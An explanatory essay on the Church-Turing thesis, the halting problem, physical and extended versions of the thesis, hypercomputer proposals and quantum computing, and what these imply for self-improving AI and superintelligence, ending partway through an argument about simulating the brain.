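# What the Church-Turing thesis implies about self-improving machines and superintelligence

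## What does the Church-Turing thesis say?

The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a very simple kind of abstract machine can work out anything a person can work out by following rules, with paper and pencil and no ingenuity. The American logician Alonzo Church and the English mathematician Alan Turing reached it separately in the mid-1930s, before there were electronic computers. Turing's abstract machine later became the standard mathematical model of a computer. People now use the thesis in debates about artificial intelligence, for instance to argue that machines must be able to match the human mind, or that there is a limit to how far machines could improve themselves. Many of these arguments rely on claims that neither Church nor Turing made in 1936.

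### A question about logic

Both men were working on a problem that the German mathematician David Hilbert had made famous, the Entscheidungsproblem, or decision problem. The problem is whether a single method can determine, for every formula of first-order logic, if that formula is provable. First-order logic is the formal language of "and", "or", "not", "all" and "some" in which mathematicians can write out axioms and proofs. In their 1928 textbook, Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann called this the main problem of mathematical logic, and they expected a method to be found.

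Hilbert had some reason for hope, because such a method exists for propositional logic, the simpler part of logic that has "and", "or" and "not" but no "all" or "some". You list every combination of true and false for the basic statements in a formula, and work out whether the formula is true for each combination. If it is true every time, it is provable. Anyone can do this without understanding what the formula means.

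Somebody who finds a method of this kind only has to show it. Proving that no method exists is harder, because the proof has to cover methods nobody has thought of yet, which requires an exact definition of a method. Logicians call the relevant kind of method "effective", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for one. It consists of a finite number of exact instructions. If nobody makes a mistake, it produces the result after a finite number of steps. A person can carry it out, at least in principle, with only paper and pencil. It requires no insight or ingenuity from that person. Because "no insight" is not a mathematical notion, Church and Turing each proposed an exact notion to replace it.

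### Turing's machines

*On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing 1936) describes a machine with a paper tape running through it. The tape is unlimited in length and divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. The machine scans one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of states. A finite table lists what the machine does next for each combination of state and scanned symbol, which may include writing or erasing a symbol, moving one square to the left or right, and going into another state.

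Turing's first example machine prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on for ever. It has four states, numbered here from 1 to 4, and starts in state 1 on a blank tape.

| State | Scanned square | What the machine does | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blank | prints 0, moves right | 2 |
| 2 | blank | moves right | 3 |
| 3 | blank | prints 1, moves right | 4 |
| 4 | blank | moves right | 1 |

After four steps the machine has printed a 0 and a 1, with a blank square after each, and is back in its starting state. Turing kept every other square free for rough notes, which this machine does not need. He showed that machines with longer tables can print the digits of π, of e, and of every real number that solves an algebraic equation with whole-number coefficients. Turing's machines print digits without end, but the version in modern textbooks starts with an input on the tape and stops when it has an answer.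 A function is computable if some Turing machine calculates it correctly, in finite time, for every input.

A table of rules is a string of symbols, so one machine can read another's table. Turing worked out a code that turns any table into a whole number. The table above becomes 31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317, in which the first ten digits, 3133253117, encode the first row. He then designed a universal machine, which can do the work of all the others. Given any machine's coded table, it looks up the rule for that machine's current state and symbol, writes down the resulting situation, and looks up the next rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the universal machine as a bare-bones logical model of almost every modern digital computer, because it keeps its program in the same memory as its data (which also means that a program can alter its own instructions).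 An ordinary laptop is also universal, provided that someone adds memory whenever it runs out.

### The argument from the human clerk

In 1936 a "computer" was a person. Thousands of people in offices and research establishments calculated by hand, often by following fixed procedures. Turing's thesis is that a Turing machine can calculate any function that a human computer can calculate by an effective method. The converse is easy to show, since a patient person can always follow a machine's table line by line.

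Turing argued for the thesis by asking what such a clerk can do in a single step. The clerk writes symbols on paper ruled into squares, like a child's arithmetic book. No calculation needs the paper's two dimensions, so the paper might as well be a tape. The clerk can use only a finite number of different symbols, because with infinitely many, some would look too alike to tell apart. The clerk can also take in only a limited number of squares at a glance. Turing pointed out that most people have to tick off the digits to see whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. The next squares must be within a limited distance for the clerk to find them at once. In one simple step the clerk changes at most one symbol, since bigger changes can be split into smaller ones.

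Turing also assumed that only a finite number of the clerk's "states of mind" matter to the calculation, again because if there were infinitely many, some would be too close together to tell apart. A clerk who needs to remember more can write it down. What the clerk does next then depends only on the present state of mind and the symbols in view. A machine with one state for each state of mind, and one rule for each combination of state and symbols, will therefore get the same results as the clerk.

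Turing gave a second version of the argument that doesn't rely on "state of mind", which may sound like a weak point in the first. Suppose that the clerk does one step at a sitting, then goes away and forgets the work. Before leaving, the clerk has to write a note with enough instructions to carry out the next step and to write the next note. The note replaces the state of mind, and it consists only of symbols on paper. Both versions of the argument apply only to a person who is following rules, and leave open what people can do when they are not.

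### Why logicians accept it without a proof

The thesis equates an everyday notion, calculation by rote, with an exact one, computation by a Turing machine. Because the everyday notion is not exact, it is hard to see how the thesis could be proved mathematically. Turing thought that all arguments for it were "fundamentally, appeals to intuition". Church presented his own version as a definition. The logician Emil Post objected that it was a working hypothesis, and that calling it a definition would blind people to the need to keep testing it.

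Logicians still disagree about the status of the thesis, though everyone in this dispute thinks it is true. Robin Gandy, a student of Turing's, thought that the argument from the clerk proves a theorem. Soare, in *Computability and Recursion*, prefers to go back to treating the thesis as a definition. He compares it with the length of a curve, an intuitive idea that mathematicians long ago defined exactly. Copeland and Shagrir, in *The Church-Turing Thesis: Logical Limit or Breachable Barrier?*, side with Turing. They grant that the conclusion follows rigorously once the assumptions about the clerk are stated exactly, but point out that nobody has proved that those assumptions cover every kind of rote calculation. Their view seems the most accurate.

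Confidence in the thesis comes partly from the failure of every attempt to find a counterexample, and partly from the agreement between different definitions of computability. In 1936 there were four: Turing's machines; Church's lambda calculus, which calculates by repeated substitution in formulas; the recursive functions, which sets of equations define; and a scheme of Post's that resembles Turing's. They look very different, but they provably pick out exactly the same functions. Church and Stephen Kleene proved this for the lambda calculus and the recursive functions, and Turing outlined a proof for his machines when he learned of Church's work.

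The agreement is evidence that the boundary is real and not an accident of notation. It is weaker evidence that nothing lies beyond it, because all four definitions could have left out the same thing. The agreement did not satisfy Kurt Gödel, the leading logician of the period. When Church suggested to him in 1934 that the lambda calculus captured effective calculation, Gödel called this "thoroughly unsatisfactory". He stayed unconvinced after Church switched to the recursive functions, although Gödel had framed that definition himself. Only Turing's paper convinced him. Soare's explanation is that Church had assumed that each step of a calculation is of the right mathematical kind, while Turing's argument from the clerk gives a reason to believe it.

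The argument rests on human limits, so it does not automatically apply to other things. Gandy pointed out that a machine with many parts might print any number of symbols at once, which no clerk can do. Later authors have therefore proposed separate theses about physical systems and about speed, and these need their own arguments.

The thesis of 1936 also sets no limit on time, memory or other resources. A computable function may take longer than the age of the universe to calculate, and a Turing machine may use any amount of tape. The truth-table method for propositional logic, for example, is an effective method even though it can be impossible to carry out in practice. The table for a formula with 100 basic statements has 2<sup>100</sup> lines, about 10<sup>30</sup>, and a chip that checked a billion lines a second would need some 40 trillion years to finish.

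### The halting problem

An exact definition of "method" makes it possible to prove that some problems cannot be solved by any method. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop. Running the program settles the question only if it stops, since a program that is still going after a year may stop the next day. A solution would be a program that always gives the right answer, yes or no, in finite time. A short proof shows that no such program exists.

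1. Suppose that there is one, and call it H. Given the text of any program P and any input, H stops and answers "yes" if P halts on that input and "no" if it does not.
2. Use H to build another program, D. The input to D is the text of a program P. D asks H whether P halts when its input is P's own text. (This is allowed, since a text is just a string of symbols and can serve as an input like any other.)
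3. If H answers "yes", D goes into an endless loop. If H answers "no", D stops.
4. Now run D on its own text. If D stops, then H answered "no", so H was wrong about D. If D runs for ever, then H answered "yes", and H was wrong again.
5. But by assumption H is never wrong. Calling another program, branching and looping are all things that a Turing machine can do, so the only thing left to give up is H.

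This is a theorem about Turing machines, and it would hold even if the Church-Turing thesis were false. The thesis is needed to conclude that, since no Turing machine solves the problem, no person can solve it by rote either.

Turing's 1936 paper, which textbooks usually credit with the result, does not contain the name "halting problem", the modern form of the problem or the usual proof, as Hamkins and Nenu (2024) point out in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* Lucas (2021), in *The origins of the halting problem*, supports the view that both the name and the first statement of the problem come from a book Martin Davis published in 1958. Turing asked a closely related question, whether a given machine will go on printing digits forever. He imagined a machine that goes through the whole numbers, tests whether each one is the code of a machine that never stops printing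 digits, and copies out one digit from each machine that passes. Eventually it reaches its own number. If it decides that its own number fails the test, it is wrong, because it does keep printing. If it decides that its own number passes, it has to find the digit it is already working out, and it gets stuck.

Turing derived from this that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether that machine will ever print a 0. He used this result to answer Hilbert's question. For each machine, he wrote down a formula of first-order logic that is provable exactly when the machine ever prints a 0. A method for deciding which formulas are provable would therefore decide which machines print a 0, so no such method can exist. Church had published the same answer a few months earlier.

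### One program for all cases, or a program for each case

It is easy to take more from the halting theorem than is in it. The two sentences below differ only in the order of "a program" and "every case", and both are true:

- There is no program that gives the right answer in every case.
- For every case, there is a program that gives the right answer.

The second holds trivially. A particular program either halts on a particular input or does not, so one of the two programs "print yes" and "print no" gives the correct answer. For example, consider a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. It halts if Goldbach's conjecture is false and runs for ever if the conjecture is true. In either case, one of the two printing programs gives the correct answer, even if nobody knows which. Similarly, for any list of a million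 cases, some program contains a table of the million correct answers.

So a single yes-or-no question is never undecidable in this sense. An undecidable problem is an infinite family of questions that no single program answers correctly in every case. Turing recognized this distinction when he wrote about the sequence that records which machines go on printing for ever. He said that, as far as anyone then knew, people might be able to work out as many of its terms as they liked, "but not by a uniform process". After enough terms, they would need an essentially new method. He also noted that one can often settle the question for a whole class of machines at once. A program can answer many cases correctly and return "unknown" for the rest.

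Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 is a different result, though people often mention the two together. It applies to any consistent system of axioms that contains elementary arithmetic and whose axioms a machine could list. Such a system has statements in its language that it can neither prove nor disprove. By a second theorem, it also cannot prove its own consistency. Turing distinguished his result from Gödel's. Gödel had found particular statements that a given system leaves open, while Turing showed that no general method can tell which formulas are provable. The two results are still connected. If a system proved or disproved every statement, a machine could decide whether a given statement was provable by listing the system's proofs in order until the statement or its negation appeared.

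### Self-improvement and superintelligence

The idea of a self-improving machine has a separate history, and its best-known source is the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, spells out Good's implicit assumption that the process repeats. Each system builds a successor that is better at AI research, so each successor should be able to go further. Good's "unquestionably" is too strong because, as *The Economics of Recursive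 Self-Improvement* (2026) points out, no explosion need follow if each further improvement is harder to find than the last.

This process is usually called recursive self-improvement. An AI system improves itself or its successors, including the ability to make further improvements. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, describes this as getting "better at getting better". On his account, a system that buys more memory of the kind it already has does not qualify, while one that invents a faster kind of memory does. Definitions otherwise vary a good deal. Some are so wide that almost any technology would fit, and others require that AI has taken over the whole process. Ord uses the term for everything from AI that helps human researchers a little to AI that does all the work, and includes cases in which the gains soon stop.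 When Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude, wrote about the subject in 2026, it meant the fully automated end of that range. According to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), the company thought that AI systems might soon design, build and train more capable successors on their own.

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best human performance in nearly every intellectual task. Good's ultraintelligent machine would be one, but a program that beats everyone at Go would not, because it is superhuman at only one thing. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher bar, requiring a system to reliably outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. According to the paper, even such a system would be neither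 all-knowing nor all-powerful.

The word "recursive" can cause confusion here because logicians have long used it in a different sense. In mathematics it originally described definitions that refer back to earlier values. For example, the factorial of a number can be defined as that number times the factorial of the number before it. In the 1930s Gödel and others widened this kind of definition until it covered, as it turned out, everything a Turing machine can calculate, and Church called the functions in the wider class "recursive" for short. From then on "recursive function" meant "computable function", even when the calculation doesn't refer back to earlier values. Soare urged logicians to drop the usage, and most specialists now write "computable", but the old term survives in many books and papers. The sentence "no recursive function solves the halting problem" therefore means that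 no Turing machine solves it, and has no bearing on whether an AI system can build a better AI system.

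## Which version applies to machines, and is it known to be true?

The 1936 thesis sets no limit on machines in general, because Turing's argument for it rests on the limits of a human clerk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Gandy as writing that it is "by no means obvious" that those limits apply to mechanical devices, and that Turing never claimed that they do. A machine that solved the halting problem would not refute the original thesis, because the thesis concerns only what people can do by rote.

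The vocabulary of logic makes this easy to miss. Logicians use "mechanical" as a synonym for "effective", so "a Turing machine can carry out any mechanical procedure" is only the original thesis, though it looks like a claim about machinery. "Computable" is just as misleading. A 1974 textbook by George Boolos and Richard Jeffrey describes certain functions as "uncomputable by any past, present, or future real machine". If "uncomputable" has its technical meaning, the sentence is true but nearly empty, because nobody can calculate these functions by rote and no machine changes that. Most readers will take it to mean that no machine could ever produce the functions' values, which is a claim about physics that Turing did not prove.

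### The claims that go by the name

Gandy was perhaps the first to separate the two ideas explicitly. In 1980 he used the name Thesis M for the claim that "what can be calculated by a machine is computable". He never quite specified what "calculated by a machine" meant, so the philosopher Jack Copeland prefers a more definite version, which he calls the maximality thesis. According to this thesis, an effective method exists for every function a machine can generate. A machine generates the squaring function, for example, if it returns the square of every number it is given. The strong form of the thesis covers every machine one can consistently describe, while the weak form covers only machines that obey the actual laws of physics.

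Two physicists went further in 1985 and made claims about all physical systems, not only machines. Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, proposed that a universal computer working "by finite means" can perfectly simulate every "finitely realizable physical system". He meant that, with the right program, nobody could tell the computer from the system by comparing their inputs and outputs. An ordinary Turing machine cannot perfectly simulate systems in classical physics, because a particle's position can take any value along a continuous line and a Turing machine has only as many possible inputs as there are whole numbers. Deutsch therefore replaced the Turing machine with a quantum computer of his own design. Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, kept to ordinary universal computers. He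 expected them to be "as powerful in their computational capabilities as any physically realizable system can be", provided that physical systems hold only a finite density of information and transmit it at a finite rate, in a space with finitely many dimensions.

Copeland and Shagrir combine the two proposals into the physical thesis that a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any chosen accuracy. This avoids the problem of continuous quantities because the simulation need not be exact.

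The extended thesis is about speed. As the computer scientist Andrew Yao stated it in 2003, if some device computes a function in time T, then a Turing machine computes it in time T<sup>k</sup>, where k is a fixed number that depends on the problem. The Turing machine may be slower, but only polynomially. With k = 2, a job that takes the device 1,000 steps takes the Turing machine a million. An exponential slowdown, to 2<sup>1000</sup> steps, would make the job impossible in practice. Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani had stated a similar thesis in 1997, for any "reasonable" model of computation and a Turing machine that can also toss coins. Yao inferred from his version that anyone who wants more efficient computers need only improve the technology for building present designs.

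| Claim | Wording, in short | Author | Kind of claim | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original thesis | A Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by rote | Church and Turing, 1936 | About human calculation | Logicians accept it |
| Thesis M | A Turing machine can calculate whatever a machine can calculate | Gandy, 1980 | About machines | False for some Newtonian machines, open for real ones |
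| Maximality thesis | An effective method exists for every function that a machine can generate | Copeland | About machines | Strong form false, weak form open |
| Physical thesis | A Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any chosen accuracy | Deutsch and Wolfram, 1985; this wording from Copeland and Shagrir | About physics | Open, with no evidence against it |
| Extended thesis | No device is more than polynomially faster than a Turing machine | Yao, 2003; Bernstein and Vazirani, 1997 (with coin tosses) | About physics and speed | In dispute because of quantum computers |

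The physical thesis entails the weak maximality thesis, since any real machine is a physical system. The reverse does not hold, because nature might contain processes that no Turing machine can simulate but that nobody can use for calculating. Yao's extended thesis also entails the weak maximality thesis, because any function that a Turing machine can compute within a certain time is one that it can compute. The reverse does not hold here either.

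The original thesis entails none of the other versions, but it is less clear whether any of them entails it. *A quantum-information-theoretic complement to a general-relativistic implementation of a beyond-Turing computer* (2014) treats the physical and the original thesis as logically independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, however, counts even a cautious thesis about physical computation as stronger than the original, because a clerk with pencil and paper is a physical system. The disagreement seems to be about whether the clerk in the original 1936 thesis, who never dies or runs out of paper, is a physical system.

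### Why the agreement of 1936 does not help

The agreement between the definitions of the 1930s is good evidence for the original thesis, and people often cite it as evidence for the claims about machines too. In 1980 Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, described the definitions as a "large zoo of different formulations of maximal classes of machines" and took their agreement to show that there is a most general kind of machine.

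The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the equivalence fallacy. Church, Kleene, Post and Turing were all trying to define what a person can calculate by an effective method, not what machines can do, so the agreement among their definitions is no reason to think that a machine can't do more.

The physical versions of the thesis make different claims. Some concern simulation, others whether the equations of physics have computable solutions, and others whether a Turing machine can calculate what an instrument would show at each moment. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini has pointed out that these formulations are often logically independent, and so show a "lack of confluence".

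The evidence therefore has to come from physics, as Deutsch accepted. He saw no purely logical reason why people could not keep building more powerful computing machines forever, but thought that physics seems to forbid it. He compared his principle with the conservation of energy. No experiment could refute either directly, but a theory that passed all its tests might contradict the principle, which would then have to be abandoned. Deutsch thought that even ordinary arithmetic depends on physics. We can build calculators because the laws of nature happen to allow physical models of addition and multiplication. Under other laws, mathematicians might have been able to define addition without anyone being able to carry it out.

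### Gandy's theorem

Gandy tried to analyse machines as Turing had analysed the clerk. He considered machines that have separate parts, work in separate steps and involve no chance. He assumed that the parts cannot be smaller than some minimum size and that no effect travels faster than light. From this he arrived at four principles.

The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970, satisfies all four. It is a grid of square cells, each of them on or off, and all the cells change at the same moment according to fixed rules. For instance, a cell that is on goes off if fewer than two of its eight neighbours are on. In plain words, the principles are these:

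1. One can describe the machine as a series of states, with a fixed rule that turns each state into the next.
2. The structure of a state has limited complexity. A machine may store lists, and lists of lists, but for any given machine the nesting stops at some fixed depth. In the Game of Life a list of pairs of cells is enough, however large the grid.
3. The machine consists of a limited number of types of basic part. Any pattern in the Game of Life is a combination of a few kinds of pair, such as "on, off" and "on, on".
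4. What happens to each part depends only on its immediate surroundings, which in the Game of Life are the eight neighbouring cells.

Gandy thought the fourth principle was the most important, and it relies on his physical assumptions. In a short time, signals can reach a part only from a short distance away, and because parts have a minimum size, only a limited number fit within that distance.

He then proved that a Turing machine can compute anything that a machine satisfying the four principles can. This is much harder to prove than the textbook result that one Turing machine can do the work of several. A Game of Life grid can be any size, so there is no upper limit to the number of cells that change at once. The theorem therefore covers the machines that Turing's argument left out.

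Gandy knew that his principles do not cover analogue machines, in which quantities vary continuously, or certain machines in Newton's physics. Newton's physics has no speed limit, so it allows "messengers travelling with arbitrary large velocities" and rigid rods of any length. Some of those machines would compute things that no Turing machine can, so Thesis M fails for them.

There are also gaps that Gandy did not notice. Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak (2018), in *Zuse's thesis, Gandy's thesis, and Penrose's thesis*, point out that his first principle does not directly apply to machines that make random choices, or to machines whose parts work without a common clock. This omission is fairly harmless, since such machines need not compute anything new. A more serious gap is that Gandy assumed, without saying so, that each state of a machine follows from the state just before it. One of the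 proposed hypercomputers violates this assumption.

Gandy's theorem gives a strong reason to think that adding more parts to ordinary digital hardware will never let it compute anything a Turing machine can't. But the theorem cannot show that nature contains only machines of the kind Gandy described. Wilfried Sieg, a philosopher who simplified Gandy's proof, therefore goes too far in thinking that Gandy's analysis is as general and convincing for machines as Turing's was for people.

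### Processes that nobody can use

A hypercomputer must do more than produce output that no Turing machine can print. Suppose someone records a 1 for every second in which an atom in a radioactive sample decays and a 0 for every other second. If the decays are truly random, as quantum mechanics suggests, and the sequence continues for ever, then almost certainly no Turing machine can print it, because there are only as many programs as whole numbers and vastly more infinite sequences. The physical thesis, read strictly, might therefore be false because of this sample, even though nobody could use it to solve a single problem.

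Piccinini (2011), in *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, deals with this by separating bold theses from modest ones. A bold thesis covers every physical process, as the physical thesis does. A modest thesis covers only the functions that a physical system can compute, and Piccinini requires that a finite observer can use the system to obtain the values of the function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives six conditions for this:

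- The user can read the inputs and outputs without error.
- A rule that does not depend on the process determines which output is right.
- The user can repeat the process and get the same result.
- The user can choose the input.
- Somebody can actually build the system.
- The system doesn't break down before it has finished.

The radioactive sample fails several of these. No rule makes a particular digit the right answer, a second run gives different digits, and there is no way to give the sample a question. Piccinini thinks only the modest thesis is a proper physical counterpart of the original, and he seems to be right for arguments about what machines can do.

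Some other results in physics also look like refutations. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that, under the ordinary wave equation in three dimensions, computable starting conditions can lead to behaviour that no Turing machine can calculate. Nobody yet knows whether those starting conditions can occur in nature. Even if they can, they would threaten only the bold thesis, because the wave is not carrying out a computation for anyone.

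A 2015 result received more attention. Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can determine, for every description of how neighbouring particles in a quantum material interact, whether the material has a spectral gap, which is a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. Their proof encodes the halting problem in the materials. This does not contradict the physical thesis. A universal machine can imitate any program exactly, step by step, although no program can tell in every case whether the imitation will ever stop. Similarly, a Turing machine might simulate each of these materials to any desired accuracy without being able to determine in every case whether there is a gap. The result counts only against a much stronger claim, that a Turing machine can calculate every aspect of every physical system, and only if such materials could exist. Cubitt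 and his co-authors concede that their models are artificial.

### Accelerating machines

A hypercomputer is a machine that gets answers no Turing machine can compute. The term comes from a 1999 article by Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, and the simplest example is the accelerating Turing machine. It works like any other Turing machine, except that each step takes half as long as the one before. If the first step takes one second, the whole run takes

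1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2 seconds,

even though it has infinitely many steps. To find out whether a given program halts, the accelerating machine does the following:

1. It writes 0 on a square that it keeps for the answer.
2. It imitates the program, one step after another.
3. If the program halts, it goes back and replaces the 0 with a 1. Otherwise it never returns to that square.

After two seconds the square holds the right answer, either way. Applying this method to the program that looks for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture would settle the conjecture in two seconds. An ordinary computer can follow the same three steps, but then the 0 is provisional, and the user never knows when it is safe to believe it.

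None of this conflicts with the halting theorem, which is about Turing machines, because no Turing machine completes infinitely many steps. But the strong maximality thesis is false, since one can describe, without contradiction, a machine that goes beyond effective methods.

Such a machine is much easier to describe than to build. Its 145th step would have to take less than 5 × 10<sup>-44</sup> seconds, and present physical theories are not reliable at times that short. Quantum mechanics also requires a part to have more energy the faster it changes state. By standard estimates, a part that changed state that quickly, and was small enough for a signal to cross it in that time, would contain enough energy to collapse into a black hole.

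In 2001 E. B. Davies described a machine that achieves the same result by rebuilding itself. It does part of a calculation, then builds a smaller, faster copy of itself, which continues the calculation and builds the next copy. This is a kind of self-improvement, and under Newtonian physics it would complete infinitely many steps in a finite time. Davies pointed out that it is impossible in our universe, because matter is made of atoms and obeys quantum mechanics, so the copies cannot keep shrinking.

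### Relativistic computers

Relativistic computers avoid this difficulty because no part of them has to speed up. They rely on time passing at different rates in different places. For someone close to a black hole, distant clocks run fast. István Németi and his colleagues in Budapest have worked out the most realistic design, which uses two ordinary computers, one on Earth and one with a traveller.

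The traveller's computer prints a 0, meaning "never halts", and sends the program to the computer on Earth. The traveller then sets off for a huge, slowly rotating black hole. The computer on Earth runs the program and sends a signal if and only if it halts. As the traveller approaches the edge of the black hole, the clock on Earth runs faster and faster relative to the traveller's own, without limit. The endless future of the computer on Earth therefore fits into a finite stretch of the traveller's time, say an hour. If a signal arrives, the traveller's computer changes the 0 to a 1. If the hour passes without a signal, the program never halts, and the 0 is correct. According to Németi, the black hole's rotation counteracts the forces that would otherwise tear the traveller apart, so a traveller on the right path survives to use the answer.

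This machine falls outside Gandy's theorem. It answers 0 when no signal has come at any stage of an endless calculation. Because that calculation has no last stage, the result can't follow from a state just before the end. Copeland and colleagues argue that the machine is still deterministic in the ordinary sense, because its starting state and the laws of nature settle the outcome.

Németi's group maintains that the design is "not in conflict with presently accepted scientific principles" and that people might build one some day. Critics have found many problems with it. Nobody knows whether space and time in our universe have the structure that the design needs. Large rotating black holes might provide it locally, but the nearest suitable one is probably out of reach for us and our descendants. An endless calculation may also need unlimited memory, and so unlimited matter, according to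 an earlier version of the article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The philosopher Tim Button argued in 2009 that a computer that has to run forever will certainly break down at some point, because even a tiny chance of failure each year adds up to certainty over an infinite number of years.

To answer the last objection, the defenders propose replacing the single computer with many that reproduce themselves and check each other's work. This might take care of the errors, but it needs even more matter. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the philosophers John Earman and John Norton are among those who think the scheme faces serious problems, while Copeland and colleagues describe the replies from Németi's side as resourceful. Copeland and Shagrir think that relativistic computers come close to being physically realistic. That seems generous, since the computer would have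 to last forever, but nobody has found a law of nature that rules the design out in principle.

### Analogue machines with exact real numbers

The third kind of hypercomputer would get its answers by measuring a physical quantity. If all programs are listed in some order, there is a number r between 0 and 1 whose nth binary digit is 1 if the nth program halts and 0 if it does not. No Turing machine can print the digits of r. But if a rod were exactly r metres long, anyone who could measure it exactly could tell whether any given program halts.

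The rod's length would have to be exact, and each further binary digit requires a measurement twice as fine. By the 34th digit, the differences in length are smaller than an atom, and by the 50th they are smaller than a proton. The rod's atoms jiggle by far more than that. Because a list of all programs is infinite, the length would also need infinitely many digits. There is no evidence that anyone can measure any quantity or make any object with unlimited precision, and nobody would know which rod had the right length.

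The best-known design of this type is a neural network. Hava Siegelmann showed in the 1990s that a network whose connection strengths can be any real numbers, exact to infinitely many digits, can compute functions that no Turing machine can. Martin Davis, who first stated the halting problem in print, attacked this line of research in *The Myth of Hypercomputation* (2004). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the objection is that the network goes beyond Turing machines only if its connection strengths are already uncomputable numbers. Building the network would require a hypercomputer to obtain those numbers first.

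Mathematicians have worked out what the classes of neural network with present or foreseeable uses can compute, and none exceeds a Turing machine. A network with finitely many units in which signals travel only forwards is equivalent to a fixed circuit of logic gates. One with loops is equivalent to a machine with a finite memory, and would need an unlimited supply of units or tape to match a Turing machine. Ordinary analogue computers, which engineers once used widely to solve equations, do not exceed a Turing machine either, since they rely only on approximate measurements. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) cites a 1986 thesis by Anastasios Vergis and colleagues that a digital computer can simulate any analogue computer with finite resources.

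### How good is the case against hypercomputers?

Each of these designs needs infinite speed, running time or precision. Critics usually point this out one design at a time. *Practical intractability* (2012) argues more generally that stating the aims of hypercomputation precisely leads at once to things that current physics forbids. If that is right, better engineering will not help. The argument depends on current physics, however, and physical theories change. Nobody yet has a complete theory of gravity at very small scales.

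Another objection is that even a working hypercomputer would be useless, because nobody could check its answers. If its answer is that a program never halts, no amount of waiting will confirm it. Deutsch answered this in 1985. Users could still discover that a machine was faulty, since a program it had classified as never halting might halt. And people trust pocket calculators because they believe the physical theory behind the design, not because they have checked all the sums. A well-tested theory could support trust in a hypercomputer in the same way. This seems a good answer, but it requires a well-tested theory of how a hypercomputer would work, which we don't have.

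Copeland and Shagrir, who are more sympathetic to hypercomputation than most, write that there is "not a shred of evidence" that anything in the actual universe goes beyond what a Turing machine can compute. They also think it "most premature" to assert that nothing does. Both statements seem right. Every computer that anyone has built computes only computable functions, so the modest thesis is a reasonable working assumption, like a well-supported but unproved law of physics. It is far less well established than the original thesis or the halting theorem.

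### Quantum computers

Quantum computers are the one exotic kind of machine that people are building, and they do not go beyond the limits Turing found, though news reports sometimes suggest that they do. In the paper that introduced the universal quantum computer, Deutsch showed that it computes exactly the same functions of whole numbers as a Turing machine.

An ordinary computer can imitate a quantum computer by brute force. A quantum computer works with qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1 rather than just one or the other. Describing the combined state of n qubits generally takes 2<sup>n</sup> numbers. An ordinary computer can store these numbers to any desired accuracy and update them after every operation to calculate the probability of each result. For 50 qubits, that means about 10<sup>15</sup> numbers, and each additional qubit doubles the amount. The imitation may be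 extremely slow, but the physical thesis sets no limit on time.

The extended thesis applies to machines, but quantum computers may be a counterexample. In 1994 Peter Shor found a method by which a quantum computer could factor a whole number into primes in polynomial time, much faster than the best known method for an ordinary computer. If a large quantum computer is physically possible, and if no ordinary method comes close to Shor's, the extended thesis is false. But some computer scientists have doubted that the quantum computer Shor's method requires is physically reasonable, and there might be a better ordinary method that nobody has found.

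Some proposals try to use quantum mechanics to solve problems that no Turing machine can solve, rather than only to compute faster. In 2002, Tien Kieu proposed that a quantum system could solve one such problem, determining whether any given equation has a solution in whole numbers. The user would set up the system so that its lowest-energy state encodes the answer, then let it settle into that state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the scheme fails because it requires infinite precision in the set-up, and because the user has to know when the system has finished settling, which no Turing machine can work out either.

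### If the physical thesis is false

Anyone who argues from the Church-Turing thesis to a limit on what machines can compute needs a claim about machines, at least the weak maximality thesis. That claim could turn out to be false, but only if some machine can compute a function that no Turing machine computes. The limit for machines would then be higher than people had thought. Engineers could add the new device to existing computers, which would still do everything they do now.

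The physical thesis could also fail without raising the ceiling on what machines can compute, if the process that broke it were as useless as radioactive noise. Roger Penrose, however, suspects that the brain already uses an uncomputable process. If quantum computers refute the extended thesis, the gain is in speed, with machines able to solve some problems much faster than Yao's version of it allows. None of these discoveries would make machines less capable than a Turing machine with the same time and memory.

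## Does the thesis show that a machine can, or cannot, match the human mind?

The Church-Turing thesis alone does not show that a machine can or cannot match the human mind, because it covers only what people can do by rote. Some nevertheless argue that it guarantees that a computer can simulate the brain, so human-level AI must be possible. Others combine it with Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that mathematicians can do something that no computer can. In this debate, matching the mind usually means performing intellectual tasks as well as people do. Whether such a machine would also be conscious is a separate question.

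### From the thesis to the brain

The argument that human-level AI is possible often goes like this:

1. The Church-Turing thesis is true.
2. Therefore a computer with enough memory can simulate the human brain.
3. A computer that simulated a human brain could do every intellectual task that the brain can do.
4. Therefore human-level AI is possible.

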